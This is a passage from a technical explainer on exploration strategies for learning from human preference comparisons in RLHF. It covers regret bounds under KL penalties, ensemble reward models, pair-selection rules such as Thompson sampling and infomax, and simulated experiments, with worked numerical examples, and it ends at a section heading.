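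In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm on this property. For each prompt, the algorithm samples the first answer from the policy that is best according to its current estimate and the second from the reference model. It then refits the estimate to all the choices so far and recomputes the policy, with no bonus for uncertain answers. They prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had proved a similar result for numeric rewards, but their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertain answers.

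The penalty helps by reducing the loss from small errors. In an ordinary bandit problem, a small error in the estimated rewards can make the system switch entirely from the best option to another, and the loss can be as large as the error. With the penalty, the same error shifts the probabilities only slightly. The objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. If errors shrink like 1/√t by round t, losses equal to the error add up to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, while losses equal to its square add up to about 10.

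The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on β. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a bound for the greedy algorithm that grows only with powers of log T but contains the factor e^(2/β). The corresponding bound for a version of UCB, which relies on optimistic estimates, has no exponential factor but is proportional to the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a new observation can differ substantially from what earlier data predicted. Greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/β) × log T is smaller than this dimension. Over 10,000 rounds, that product is about 68 with β = 1 and about 4.5 billion with β = 0.1.

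Wang and colleagues tested this tradeoff in a small simulation with numeric rewards, three contexts, three options and five candidate reward functions, varying β from 2 down to 0.0005. The greedy algorithm had much lower regret than UCB when the penalty was strong or moderate, but UCB had lower regret once the penalty was weak enough. Wu and colleagues' simulation used six options and only β = 1, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret than methods with an optimistic bonus. So the crossover seems real, but the penalty strength at which it occurs depends on the problem. Neither simulation resembles a language model, which has an enormous number of possible answers.

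With a very weak penalty, the problem becomes an ordinary bandit again. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows where this happens for K options, T rounds and numeric rewards. When the penalty strength β is above roughly √(K/T), an optimistic algorithm can keep its regret close to logarithmic. Below that, any algorithm's regret must grow like √(KT) in the worst case. For 100 options and a million rounds, the threshold is about β = 0.01.

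### What penalised regret leaves out

All these results measure regret against the *penalised optimum*, the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Users experience only the answers, not the penalty, and Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret might not have the best ordinary regret.

Suppose a reference model writes answers A and B equally often, and A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The table shows how the penalised optimum behaves. Its penalised regret is zero in every row by definition.

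| β | Share of replies that use B | Reward lost over 10,000 replies | Factor e^(2/β) in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2,689 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 67 | 22,026 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 0.5 | 485 million |

With a strong penalty, the greedy algorithm has a good guarantee, but it converges to a policy that gives more than a quarter of users the bad answer. Weakening the penalty makes the policy it converges to almost perfect, but the guarantee becomes useless. The randomness that makes deliberate exploration unnecessary is therefore a kind of exploration, and it gives some users worse answers even if we call it regularisation.

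The regret in Wu and colleagues' theorem also leaves out the second answer, which always comes from the reference model. In the example, that answer has an average reward of 0.5 no matter how much the system learns. Even if the first answer were perfect, the average regret would stay at 0.25 per comparison, though the weak regret would be zero. A developer paying raters might not mind this, but a user would see an answer from the unimproved model in every comparison.

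The proofs also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the best possible answer beats the worst only 73% of the time. A correct answer surely beats gibberish more often than that. If it wins 99% of the time, the rewards differ by 4.6, and the exponent 2/β in the bound becomes 4.6 times as large.

### Good answers the model almost never writes

Greedy training has worked fairly well in practice. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers have produced strong open chatbots with fewer than 100,000 samples. But we can't tell from such results which good answers never came up.

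Suppose the reference model writes an answer with reward 1 once in a million attempts, and every other answer has reward 0. The rare answer has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts. With β = 1, the penalised optimum would give it less than three times in a million, so a system that never discovers it has almost no penalised regret, even though its users lose nearly the whole reward every time. With β = 0.05, the penalised optimum would give it 99.8% of the time. Missing it is then a serious failure, but it is still hard to find, and the greedy bound contains a factor above 10¹⁷, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

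This example is the worst case because feedback on common answers reveals nothing about the rare one. Often it does reveal something. If users consistently prefer the shorter of two ordinary programs, a reward model may predict that an unusually short one would be better still, and training would then make that program more likely before anyone had seen it. Greedy learning can therefore reach a rare answer in small steps when common answers share its merits to a lesser degree, but it will have difficulty reaching one that uses a completely different approach.

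*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), by Xie and colleagues, uses optimism to address the limits of passive sampling. Suppose two reward functions fit the past choices equally well, but one gives an unfamiliar kind of answer a reward of 0 and the other gives it 2. A greedy learner has no reason to prefer the second, but an optimistic learner adopts it because a better policy is possible under it, and so makes the unfamiliar answers more likely. Either those answers are good and the system has found an improvement, or users reject them and the optimistic reward function no longer fits the data. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed stays manageable for a broad class of models, provided the range of rewards is small.

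Optimism doesn't entirely remove the coverage problem. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that bonuses of this kind usually depend on averages over the current policy's own answers, which are hard to estimate from past data with limited coverage. This matters most for answers the policy has rarely written.

The range of rewards causes a separate difficulty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF, including Xie and colleagues', require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with this range. An answer that is far better than its opponent wins almost every time, and so does an even better answer, so it is hard to tell from the votes which of the two strong answers is better.

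If two strong answers have rewards 5 and 6 and a weak answer from the reference model has reward 0, the strong answers beat the weak one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 4,100 comparisons in total. If users compare the strong answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

This is a serious problem for algorithms that always draw the second answer from the reference model, such as Wu and colleagues'. As the policy improves, comparing it with the reference model tests it less and less. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead divides training into intervals. It draws the second answer from a fixed policy during each interval, then replaces that policy with the newly trained one at the end. It also applies optimism to the chance of beating the second answer rather than to the reward.

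The proof relies on bounding an answer's loss in reward by its loss in win rate. If the rewards of the answer and its opponent differ by at most 1, the loss in reward is at most 20 × R_max times the loss in win rate, where R_max is the range of rewards. A small loss in win rate therefore guarantees a fairly small loss in reward, and the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with R_max. In a live product, a stronger second answer is both more informative and better for the user who reads it.

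Passive sampling from an up-to-date model can still be slow. In Asghari and colleagues' simulations, a system learned faster from pairs chosen to be informative than from random pairs of its own answers. This is compatible with the theory of greedy learning, because most of its guarantees bound how fast regret grows and leave constant factors largely unspecified. Halving the number of comparisons needed could matter a great deal to a developer.

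### Putting a limit on exploration

If some deliberate exploration is worthwhile, a developer can still limit how much reward is lost to it. *Conservative bandit* algorithms keep the total reward above a set fraction of what a baseline, such as the existing model, would have received. Bastani and colleagues credit this idea to two 2016 papers, one by Yifan Wu and colleagues on ordinary bandits and one by Kazerouni and colleagues that extended it to problems with contexts.

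Suppose the existing model earns a reward of 2 per reply, and the developer requires the system's total reward to stay at or above 95% of what the existing model would have earned. The system must then average at least 1.9 per reply. Each reply from the existing model adds 0.1 to the budget, and each new kind of answer changes the budget by its reward minus 1.9.

| Reward of the new answer | Effect on the budget | Largest share of replies that can use it |
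|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.9 | 5% |
| 1 | −0.9 | 10% |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 20% |
| 2.5 | +0.6 | No limit |

The new answer's reward is unknown in advance, so the system has to assume a pessimistic value until the evidence improves. It can't explore at the start because it needs 19 ordinary replies to offset one worthless answer. Later, successful discoveries make room for further experiments. The limit therefore slows learning most at the beginning, when the system has the least evidence.

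A percentage limit doesn't work well with comparisons, because comparisons don't show the overall level of reward. If every reward in the example were 10 higher, the existing model would earn 12, the limit would be 11.4, and the system could use the worst answer for 30% of replies instead of 5%. A developer could instead limit the total shortfall in units of reward, since comparisons do show differences in reward. The developer could also use a measure with a natural zero, such as the share of users who say that their problem was solved.

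### Who bears the cost

A limit on total loss doesn't control who suffers it. After 1,000 ordinary replies, the limit in the example lets the system give 52 people in a row a worthless answer, and all of them could belong to the same group.

Smaller groups are at a disadvantage even when the system applies the same rule to every group. Suppose 9,000 office workers and 1,000 schoolchildren use a chatbot. The two groups like different styles, and learning either group's preference takes 200 comparisons, each losing 0.5 of reward. Each group therefore loses 100 in total, which is about 0.01 per office worker and 0.1 per child. The system also finishes learning about the office workers after about 220 prompts across all users, but needs about 2,000 to finish learning about the children.

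If knowing the right style is worth 0.3 to each later user in a group, both groups gain more than they lose. The 800 remaining children gain a total of 240. If the group had only 300 children, the 100 who came after the experiment would gain a total of 30, which is less than the experiment's loss of 100. Exploring for a very small group can therefore leave that group worse off.

Avoiding exploration doesn't necessarily protect the smaller group. A greedy system that learns one style for everybody would mostly follow the office workers' preferences. Suppose the existing model gives everyone a reward of 2, while a new style gives office workers 2.2 and children 0.8. The average rises to 2.06, so the new style satisfies even a rule that allows no loss in total reward, but the children's reward falls by 60%.

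When the groups have similar tastes, the effect is reversed. Children benefit from what the system learned with office workers and get few of the worse answers it gives while learning. But the system can't confirm that tastes are similar without some feedback from the children.

One remedy is to keep a separate budget for each group, so that gains for office workers can't offset losses among children. But the children's budget would grow only a ninth as fast, and the system would take longer to learn what they need. It would also have to identify which users are children, and a chatbot may have no reliable or acceptable way to do that.

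## How algorithms choose which two answers to show

A system that explores deliberately has to identify which of its reward estimates are unreliable, and a single reward model can't do this. If the model gives answer A a 50% chance of beating answer B, the two may be equally good, or the model's training data may have included nothing like them. More votes would remove the uncertainty in the second case, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*, but not in the first, where it comes from noise in people's choices.

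One way to measure how much the system would learn from a vote is to train several reward models on the same past votes and look at where they disagree. Suppose half of them give answer A a 95% chance of beating answer B and the other half give it 5%. The average is 50%, but the disagreement shows that the system would learn something from a vote on this pair.

### Many reward models on one language model

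Training dozens of full-size reward models would take a lot of computation, so in practice they share one language model, which converts the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. A small network called a *head* then converts the embedding into a reward. An *ensemble* is a set of heads that share a language model. The language model processes each answer once, and each extra head adds little computation.

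*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Liu and colleagues use 20 heads on a model with 0.4 billion parameters. Asghari and colleagues use 100 heads on a model with 9 billion parameters, which increases its size by well under 5%.

An ensemble is a simple kind of *epistemic neural network*. Such a network takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. In an ensemble, the index is the number of the head. Picking a head at random therefore approximates sampling from the plausible reward functions, as Thompson sampling requires.

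A developer can check whether the disagreement is meaningful by looking at predictions for several votes together. In the example with the 95% and 5% predictions, the ensemble gives a 90.5% chance that two users in a row choose the same answer, while a single model that predicts 50% for each vote gives a 50% chance. Dwaracherla and colleagues repeatedly picked two comparisons at random, drew a series of votes from those two, and scored the prediction for the whole series. Their single model and their ensemble predicted individual votes about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting the series.

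### Why the heads must stay different

All the heads learn from the same votes, so their predictions should converge for familiar kinds of answer, but they should still differ for unfamiliar ones. If training made the predictions the same for every answer, the ensemble would be no more useful than one reward model.

The heads start with different random weights, and training has to preserve some of that difference. Developers often penalise large weights, which pulls every weight toward zero and would tend to make the heads alike. Dwaracherla and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, instead pull each head toward its own starting weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues also weaken the pull as votes accumulate, so the evidence gradually outweighs the random start.

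Asghari and colleagues instead build each head by adding the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns. The second network learns to correct the first where there are votes, but elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the heads disagree. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, also vary the data by training each member of an ensemble on its own random resample of the feedback, although they tested this only on a small artificial problem.

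### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a language model has written four answers to a prompt, and an ensemble with three heads scores them as follows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Head 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Head 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.77 | 1.70 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The heads all rate a and b as good and c as mediocre. Their ratings differ slightly on whether a or b is better, and a great deal on d.

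The system can judge how informative a vote would be by calculating how much the heads' predictions of that vote vary. For c against d, the differences in reward are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into chances of 0.924, 0.378 and 0.731 that c wins. Their average is 0.678, and they differ from it by 0.247, −0.300 and 0.053. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.154. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of heads, gives a variance of 0.077.

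| Pair | Chance that the first answer wins, by head | Variance | Average estimated reward of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.622, 0.378, 0.550 | 0.016 | 1.73 |
| a and c | 0.818, 0.731, 0.786 | 0.002 | 1.13 |
| a and d | 0.982, 0.622, 0.909 | 0.036 | 0.63 |
| b and c | 0.731, 0.818, 0.750 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| b and d | 0.971, 0.731, 0.891 | 0.015 | 0.60 |
| c and d | 0.924, 0.378, 0.731 | 0.077 | 0.00 |

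The best pair for the user is a and b, while the heads' predictions vary most for c and d. Most of the selection rules differ in how they weigh these two columns.

### Rules that ignore uncertainty

*Passive sampling* shows two different random samples from the language model. If the four answers are equally likely, each of the six pairs comes up one time in six, and the average estimated reward is 0.87. Half of the comparisons include d. Another third compare a or b with c, where the heads' predictions barely differ and a vote provides little information.

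*Boltzmann sampling* uses the estimated rewards but not their uncertainty. It picks the first answer with probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), then picks the second from the rest in the same way. A lower temperature τ makes it favour high rewards more strongly. With the average rewards in the example, it shows a and b about 60% of the time at τ = 1 and practically always at τ = 0.1. A very high temperature makes it the same as passive sampling.

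A low temperature is good for users as long as the estimates are right. But suppose head 2 gave d a reward of 2.5 instead of 1.0. Head 2 would then rank d first, but d's average across the three heads would be only 0, so Boltzmann sampling at τ = 0.1 would practically never show it. Even if head 2 was right, the system would get almost no feedback on d to confirm it.

Dwaracherla and colleagues show how this can happen with one prompt from their simulation. The simulated users preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time, but a system with Boltzmann sampling came to favour the second and still did after 40,000 comparisons. A system with double Thompson sampling also favoured the second answer for a while, but its range of uncertainty always included the possibility that the first was better, and it eventually corrected the mistake. They chose this prompt to explain the difference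 between the two methods, so it doesn't show how often that difference matters.

### Double Thompson sampling

*Double Thompson sampling*, which Huasen Wu and Xin Liu proposed for dueling bandits in 2016, runs in two steps:

1. Draw a head at random and pick the answer that it scores highest.
2. Draw heads again until one of them gives a different highest answer, and show that as well.

In the example, heads 1 and 3 rank a first, and head 2 ranks b first. The rule therefore always shows a and b, never c or d, and the average estimated reward is 1.73. The rule is suited to serving users because each answer it shows is the best one under at least one plausible reward function.

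This doesn't guarantee that both answers are good on average. If head 2 gave d a reward of 2.5, the rule would show a and d every time, and the average would fall to 0.88. Because double Thompson sampling must show two different answers, it explores much more than ordinary Thompson sampling. If 19 of 20 heads rank a first and one ranks d first, ordinary Thompson sampling picks d in 5% of draws, but double Thompson sampling includes d in every comparison. If that one head is badly wrong, every user sees a bad second answer until new votes correct the head.

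A live product could avoid this by showing a single answer whenever the first two draws agree. With the same 20 heads, users would get a comparison for 9.5% of prompts and see only answer a for nearly all the others.

### Infomax

*Infomax* shows the pair whose predicted vote has the highest variance, regardless of reward. In the example, that pair is c and d, whose average estimated reward is 0.

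Asghari and colleagues give an example of the rule's selections. The prompt asks whether a passage about getting water from vegetables expresses a negative or a positive sentiment. Of 16 sampled answers, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a vote between them shows only a preference in wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A vote between those gives evidence about which answer is right, but at least one of them must be wrong or unhelpful.

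The algorithm has to use the variance of the predicted vote, not of the difference in reward. Liu and colleagues also tested a pure-exploration rule that uses the difference in reward. In the example, that rule would pick a and d, because their reward difference has a variance of 3.06, compared with 2.25 for c and d. But much of the disagreement about a and d is over whether a is better by 2.3 or by 4.0. The chance that a wins is 91% in the first case and 98% in the second, so a vote gives little evidence about which is right.

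Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax may collect information that doesn't help find the best answer. It can keep refining the reward estimate for an answer already known to be poor. The pair c and d looks like an example, because all three heads score both answers below a.

A vote on c and d can still be useful if it shows which head to trust. Suppose that exactly one of the three heads is right and that each is equally likely to be. A win for d makes head 2, the one that prefers b to a, much more credible. The expected reward of b then rises to 1.85 and that of a falls to 1.62, so the system should switch to b even though b wasn't in the comparison.

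### Different second answers for users and raters

Liu and colleagues' algorithm always picks the first answer by Thompson sampling. When users are judging, it picks the second by drawing heads until a different answer comes up, as in double Thompson sampling. When paid raters are judging, it picks the answer whose comparison with the first has the highest variance.

If the paid-rater version draws head 1 or head 3, the first answer is a. The variance is 0.016 against b, 0.002 against c and 0.036 against d, so it shows a and d, with an average estimated reward of 0.63. If it draws head 2, the first answer is b, and the variance is very slightly higher against a than against d, so it shows b and a. This version is a compromise between double Thompson sampling and infomax, because it keeps one answer that may be the best and uses the other to learn.

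If we again assume that one of the three heads is right, we can calculate the value of one vote on each pair. This value is the expected increase in reward for each later user who sends the same prompt and gets the answer that looks best after the vote.

| Pair | Reward lost now, compared with a and b | Gain for each later user from one vote |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 0.011 |
| a and d | 1.10 | 0.054 |
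| c and d | 1.73 | 0.073 |

When a user compares the answers, the best of these pairs is a and b if there are up to 25 later users, a and d if there are 26 to 32, and c and d if there are 33 or more. When a paid rater compares them, the reward lost now doesn't count, so c and d is always best.

This seems to favour infomax for paid labelling, but the calculation counts a vote about d as evidence about b only because head 2 rates both highly. In a real ensemble, such a link may be an accident of the random starting weights. The same votes also train the language model. A vote between two poor answers teaches it to write the less poor one, while a vote that includes a good answer can teach it to write the good one. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the paid-rater version produced a better final model than pure exploration did.

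### Upper confidence bounds

Verma and colleagues, in their work on neural dueling bandits, use an upper confidence bound only for the second answer. They show the answer y₁ with the highest estimated reward and choose the second to maximise

r̂(y) + ν × σ(y, y₁)

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, σ measures the uncertainty about the difference between y and y₁, and ν sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. They compute σ from the record of past comparisons instead of an ensemble. They describe each answer by how changes in the network's weights would affect its score. σ is small if earlier pairs have often differed in the same way as y and y₁, and large if the difference is new.

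An ensemble can supply a similar number, the standard deviation of the heads' reward differences. In the example, where the first answer is a, the standard deviation of the difference from a is 0.51 for b, 0.25 for c and 1.75 for d. With ν = 1, b scores 1.70 + 0.51 = 2.21 and d scores −0.50 + 1.75 = 1.25, so the system shows b. With ν = 2, b scores 2.73 and d scores 3.00, so it shows d. The developer can move from the pair that suits users to the one that suits raters by changing ν. Verma and colleagues also have a random version, which draws a score for each possible second answer from a bell curve with a width proportional to σ and shows the answer with the highest score.

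When ν is below about 0.13, answer a itself scores highest, so the system shows it twice. Repeating an answer suits a system that serves users, once it is confident enough. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rule to paid labelling, where only the final policy counts. Its version excludes the first answer from the second choice, so every comparison provides some information. It also chooses the prompt with the most uncertain pair of answers.

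They still give raters the best-looking answer and a promising alternative, on the grounds that comparisons with poor answers reveal less about which answer is best. Infomax conflicts with this advice, as does Liu and colleagues' rule for raters, though less strongly. The advice is sound if a vote about one answer gives the system little information about others. But if the reward model generalises well from one answer to another, showing a poor answer can reveal more, as with c and d.

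### Information-directed sampling

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's *information-directed sampling* (2014) compares the cost and benefit of an action directly. It chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, that minimises

(expected regret)² / (information gained about which option is best)

In the example, the best answer has a reward of 2.0 under heads 1 and 2 and 1.8 under head 3, which averages 1.93. Subtracting a pair's average estimated reward from 1.93 gives that pair's expected regret. The information gained is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, about whether a or b is best.

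| Pair | Expected regret | Information (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.20 | 0.028 | 1.4 |
| a and d | 1.30 | 0.117 | 14.4 |
| c and d | 1.93 | 0.146 | 25.6 |

The rule shows a and b, although a vote on c and d would provide five times as much information. Because the rule squares the regret, a pair with twice the regret has to provide four times the information to be equally attractive. Showing a twice has a regret of only 0.17, but it provides no information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is infinite.

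The choice of a and b differs from the earlier calculation, in which c and d was the best pair once there were at least 33 later users, because that calculation allowed only one vote. For the regret of one comparison of c and d, the system can make almost ten comparisons of a and b, which together provide up to 0.27 bits. A system that serves users therefore does better to collect many low-regret votes, whereas a developer who pays raters per vote should want as much information as possible from each.

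Asghari and colleagues give their method a confusingly similar name, "information-directed exploration", but it is infomax because it picks the pair with the highest variance and ignores regret.

### Searching a few candidates

The rules assume a short list of answers, but a language model could write far too many texts for a system to score them all. So the system samples some candidates from the model and applies the rule to those. Dwaracherla and colleagues sample 100 candidates for each prompt, Liu and colleagues 20, and Asghari and colleagues 16.

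The candidate answers must differ enough for the selection rule to matter. When Asghari and colleagues generate candidates for feedback, their model chooses each token (a word or part of one) at random from the five most likely, whereas it always chooses the most likely token when they test its quality.

The heads are small, so checking every pair takes little computation, whether there are 16 candidates (120 pairs) or 100 (4,950 pairs). Writing the candidates takes much more. A live product would have to write them all before showing the user a comparison, which could make every reply slower and more expensive.

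The number of candidates also limits what the system can discover, because none of the rules can select an answer that isn't among them. An answer that the language model writes 1% of the time has a 15% chance of being among 16 candidates, an 18% chance with 20, and a 63% chance with 100.

### Training the policy alongside the reward models

Dwaracherla and colleagues never change the language model. Their system improves by learning to pick the best of 100 candidate answers, so it can't do better than the best answer the original model writes. Liu and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues update the language model as votes arrive, which makes good answers more common among later candidates.

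However, training only on the votes could weaken exploration. Liu and colleagues point out that it would average out the differences between the heads, so the language model might rarely write answers that only one head rates highly. Thompson sampling would then seldom find such an answer among the candidates, even when it drew that head.

After the first 1,000 samples, only 70% of the language model's training data comes from real votes. For the other 30%, a randomly chosen head from the ensemble decides which of two answers wins. This encourages the language model to write answers that each head would rate highly. The heads train only on real votes, because otherwise they would learn from their own guesses.

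Asghari and colleagues update everything after each batch of 64 votes:

1. The votes train the shared language model inside the reward model, along with a main head that gives the system's best single estimate of reward.
2. The 100 ensemble heads train on the same votes, while the shared model stays fixed.
3. The main head then trains the policy, which is a separate model.

If the main head gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, that answer's training signal is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the other answer gets −0.3. Both signals then get a small positive constant, called an "affirmative nudge", because without it the model's performance eventually collapsed. The policy trains on the pair that received the vote and on the candidates with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It also trains on a second batch of 64 prompts for which nobody votes. The ensemble thus selects the answers people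 compare, while the main head provides training signals for many more answers than people judge.

### Optimism in the training loss

Another approach needs neither an ensemble nor a rule for picking pairs, because it makes the language model itself more likely to write unfamiliar answers. It starts from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model. In DPO, the quantity

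β × log(policy(y) / reference(y))

takes the place of the reward of answer y. Training on votes raises it for winners relative to losers. XPO, the algorithm in Xie and colleagues' *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, and SELM, from Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024), both add an optimistic term to the DPO loss, and Liu and colleagues consider the two designs very similar.

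The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains what optimism requires here. Taking its logarithm gives r̂(y) = β log(policy(y)/reference(y)) + β log Z, where β log Z is the highest value that the penalised objective can reach. An optimistic learner favours reward functions for which this value is high. Since votes determine only differences in reward, we can set the average reward of the reference model's answers to zero. The highest value is then

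β log Z = −β × average of log(policy(y) / reference(y))

with the average taken over answers from the reference model. To make this larger, training has to lower the probability of the answers that the reference model usually gives, which leaves more probability for unusual ones.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, with β = 1. If the policy is identical to the reference model, the value is 0. If the policy gives each answer half the time, the value is 0.37, and the policy's implied reward is 2.2 higher for the unusual answer than for the ordinary one. If a user then prefers the ordinary answer, that vote adds 2.3 to the training loss, compared with 0.69 if the policy had stayed identical to the reference model. A few such votes can outweigh the optimistic term, unless the developer has given that term a very high weight.

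Xie and colleagues bound the number of comparisons needed to reach a good policy, so their method is mainly suited to paid labelling. It can also run in a live product, but users would then see the answers whose quality the policy overestimates.

### When the heads agree too much

An ensemble is overconfident if its heads disagree less than they should, given how little the system has learned. Suppose the averages in the example stay the same but each head's scores are a tenth as far from them. The scores for a become 1.79, 1.74 and 1.77, and those for b become 1.68, 1.73 and 1.69, so all three heads now rank a first.

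| Rule | Pair shown with the original disagreement | Pair shown with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | a and b | a and one of the others at random |
| Thompson sampling, then greatest disagreement (for raters) | a and d, or a and b | a and d |
| Infomax | c and d | c and d |
| Upper confidence bound with ν = 1 | a and b | a twice |
| Information-directed sampling | a and b | a twice |

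Infomax's choice doesn't change, because it depends on which pair has the most disagreement, not how much. Upper confidence bounds and information-directed sampling stop exploring, even if b is better than a.

Double Thompson sampling has a different problem. Its second step looks for a head that ranks another answer first, but no head does. Dwaracherla and colleagues' version stops after 30 draws and picks a candidate at random, so a user who could have seen b may see d instead. Liu and colleagues' version for users, as written, would keep drawing forever, so a working system needs a similar fallback.

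The heads can also be wrong about only one kind of answer, which is harder to notice. Suppose d really has a reward of 3, but all three heads give it −0.5. This could happen because every head uses the same embedding, which may leave out whatever makes d good. Infomax, both of Liu and colleagues' versions, information-directed sampling and the upper confidence bound with ν = 1 would then all keep showing a and b instead of d. Passive sampling would still show d in half of its comparisons, because it doesn't use the reward estimates. But if the developer trains the policy with those estimates, passive sampling will show d less often.

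XPO and SELM have no ensemble, but if the weight of the optimistic term is too small, they behave almost like ordinary DPO with passive sampling. Boltzmann sampling doesn't use disagreement among ensemble members, so an overconfident ensemble doesn't make it worse.

These predictions come from working through the rules step by step, because Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues don't report any test with a deliberately overconfident ensemble. Dwaracherla and colleagues did try three settings for how much their heads differed at the start, and kept the one that worked best for each method. They could repeat the whole experiment for each setting because their users were simulated, but the developer of a live product can't rerun the same users under three settings.

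The developer can check the ensemble's predictions against votes held out from its training. But if the selection rule chose all of those comparisons, they will include few of the answers that the ensemble scored too low. For a fairer test, the developer could show answers sampled without the rule on a small, random share of prompts, though some of those users would get worse answers.

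## Simulated experiments that compare the strategies

A fair comparison of selection rules would need the same users to try each rule without being influenced by the ones they tried before, which real users can't do. Researchers therefore use a *simulated judge*, usually a large reward model trained on real people's choices, though it can also be a chatbot told to pick the better answer. The judge can evaluate the same prompts as often as the experiment requires.

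Most of these experiments test only how good the model is at the end, which is what matters when paid raters make the comparisons. To find out how users would have fared, the experimenter also has to score the answers the system showed while learning.

### An experiment that scored both

Liu and colleagues ran one such experiment in November 2024. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, already trained to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, the model wrote 20 summaries, a selection rule picked two of them, and a judge chose the better one. The judge was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that was near the top of a public ranking at the time. Each run was limited to 50,000 judgements, and they repeated every experiment three times with different random starts.

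The experiments compared the paper's two versions of Thompson sampling, one for users and one for raters, with a pure-exploration rule that shows the pair of answers on which the heads disagree most. They measured win rates for both the answers shown during learning and the latest model.

| Rule | Answers shown during learning | Improvement of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling for both answers (for users) | Best | Slowest |
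| Thompson sampling, then greatest disagreement (for raters) | In between | Fastest |
| Greatest disagreement for both answers | Worst | In between |

The model learned least under the rule that gave users the best answers, as we would expect from bandit theory. But it didn't learn most when users got the worst answers. Keeping one good answer in each pair improved both the answers users received and the model's learning.

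Liu and colleagues give two reasons why Thompson sampling for both answers taught the model slowly. It always picks two answers of similarly high quality, so it explores less. They also think that such pairs produce smaller updates when the language model trains on them. But DPO multiplies each update by a weight that is 0.5 if the model rates the two answers equally and only 0.12 if it already rates the winner higher by 2, so similar quality doesn't make the update small. The update can be small when the two answers are worded similarly, because a change that makes one more likely then also makes the other more likely, and the two halves of the update largely cancel.

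The result for pure exploration doesn't fully apply to infomax, because Liu and colleagues' pure-exploration rule measures disagreement about the difference in reward rather than about the vote, as infomax does. Their rule for raters also uses the vote, so it may have beaten pure exploration partly because it measured disagreement better, not only because it kept one good answer.

### When few users see a comparison

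Whether a live product should use Thompson sampling for both answers depends on how many prompts get a comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule for raters lowers the win rate of the answers in comparisons by 5 percentage points but raises the win rate of the latest model by 1 point. If every user sees a comparison, the rule for raters is worse for them. If only one prompt in 100 gets a comparison, the other 99 get a single answer from the latest model, and the average win rate rises by 0.94 points. The two rules give the same average win rate when one prompt in six gets a comparison.

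A product that rarely asks for a comparison has a good reason to use the rule for raters, as long as the answers it shows are tolerable. Liu and colleagues' first measure covers only the answers in comparisons, so it is the right measure for a product that always shows two answers.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. A summary that contradicts the story counts as one loss, the same as a summary only slightly worse than the baseline's. Pure exploration probably shows more answers with errors that serious, so the win rates may understate the harm it does.

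### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs

Liu and colleagues' full method needed between a fifth and a half as many judgements as passive sampling to reach the same win rate. But it differs from passive sampling both in choosing the pairs and in training the language model on extra comparisons that the ensemble judges by itself.

In experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing pairs improved on passive sampling, and adding the ensemble's own judgements improved the result further. Choosing pairs therefore accounts for only part of the headline gain, which came from using both.

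The full method also beat passive sampling with Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SLiC, though DPO gained the most from it. The benefit therefore probably doesn't depend on a single model size or training method. However, all these tests used the same task, summarizing Reddit posts, and these summaries are short and more alike than the answers to a chatbot's usual mix of prompts.

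### Tests of XPO and APL

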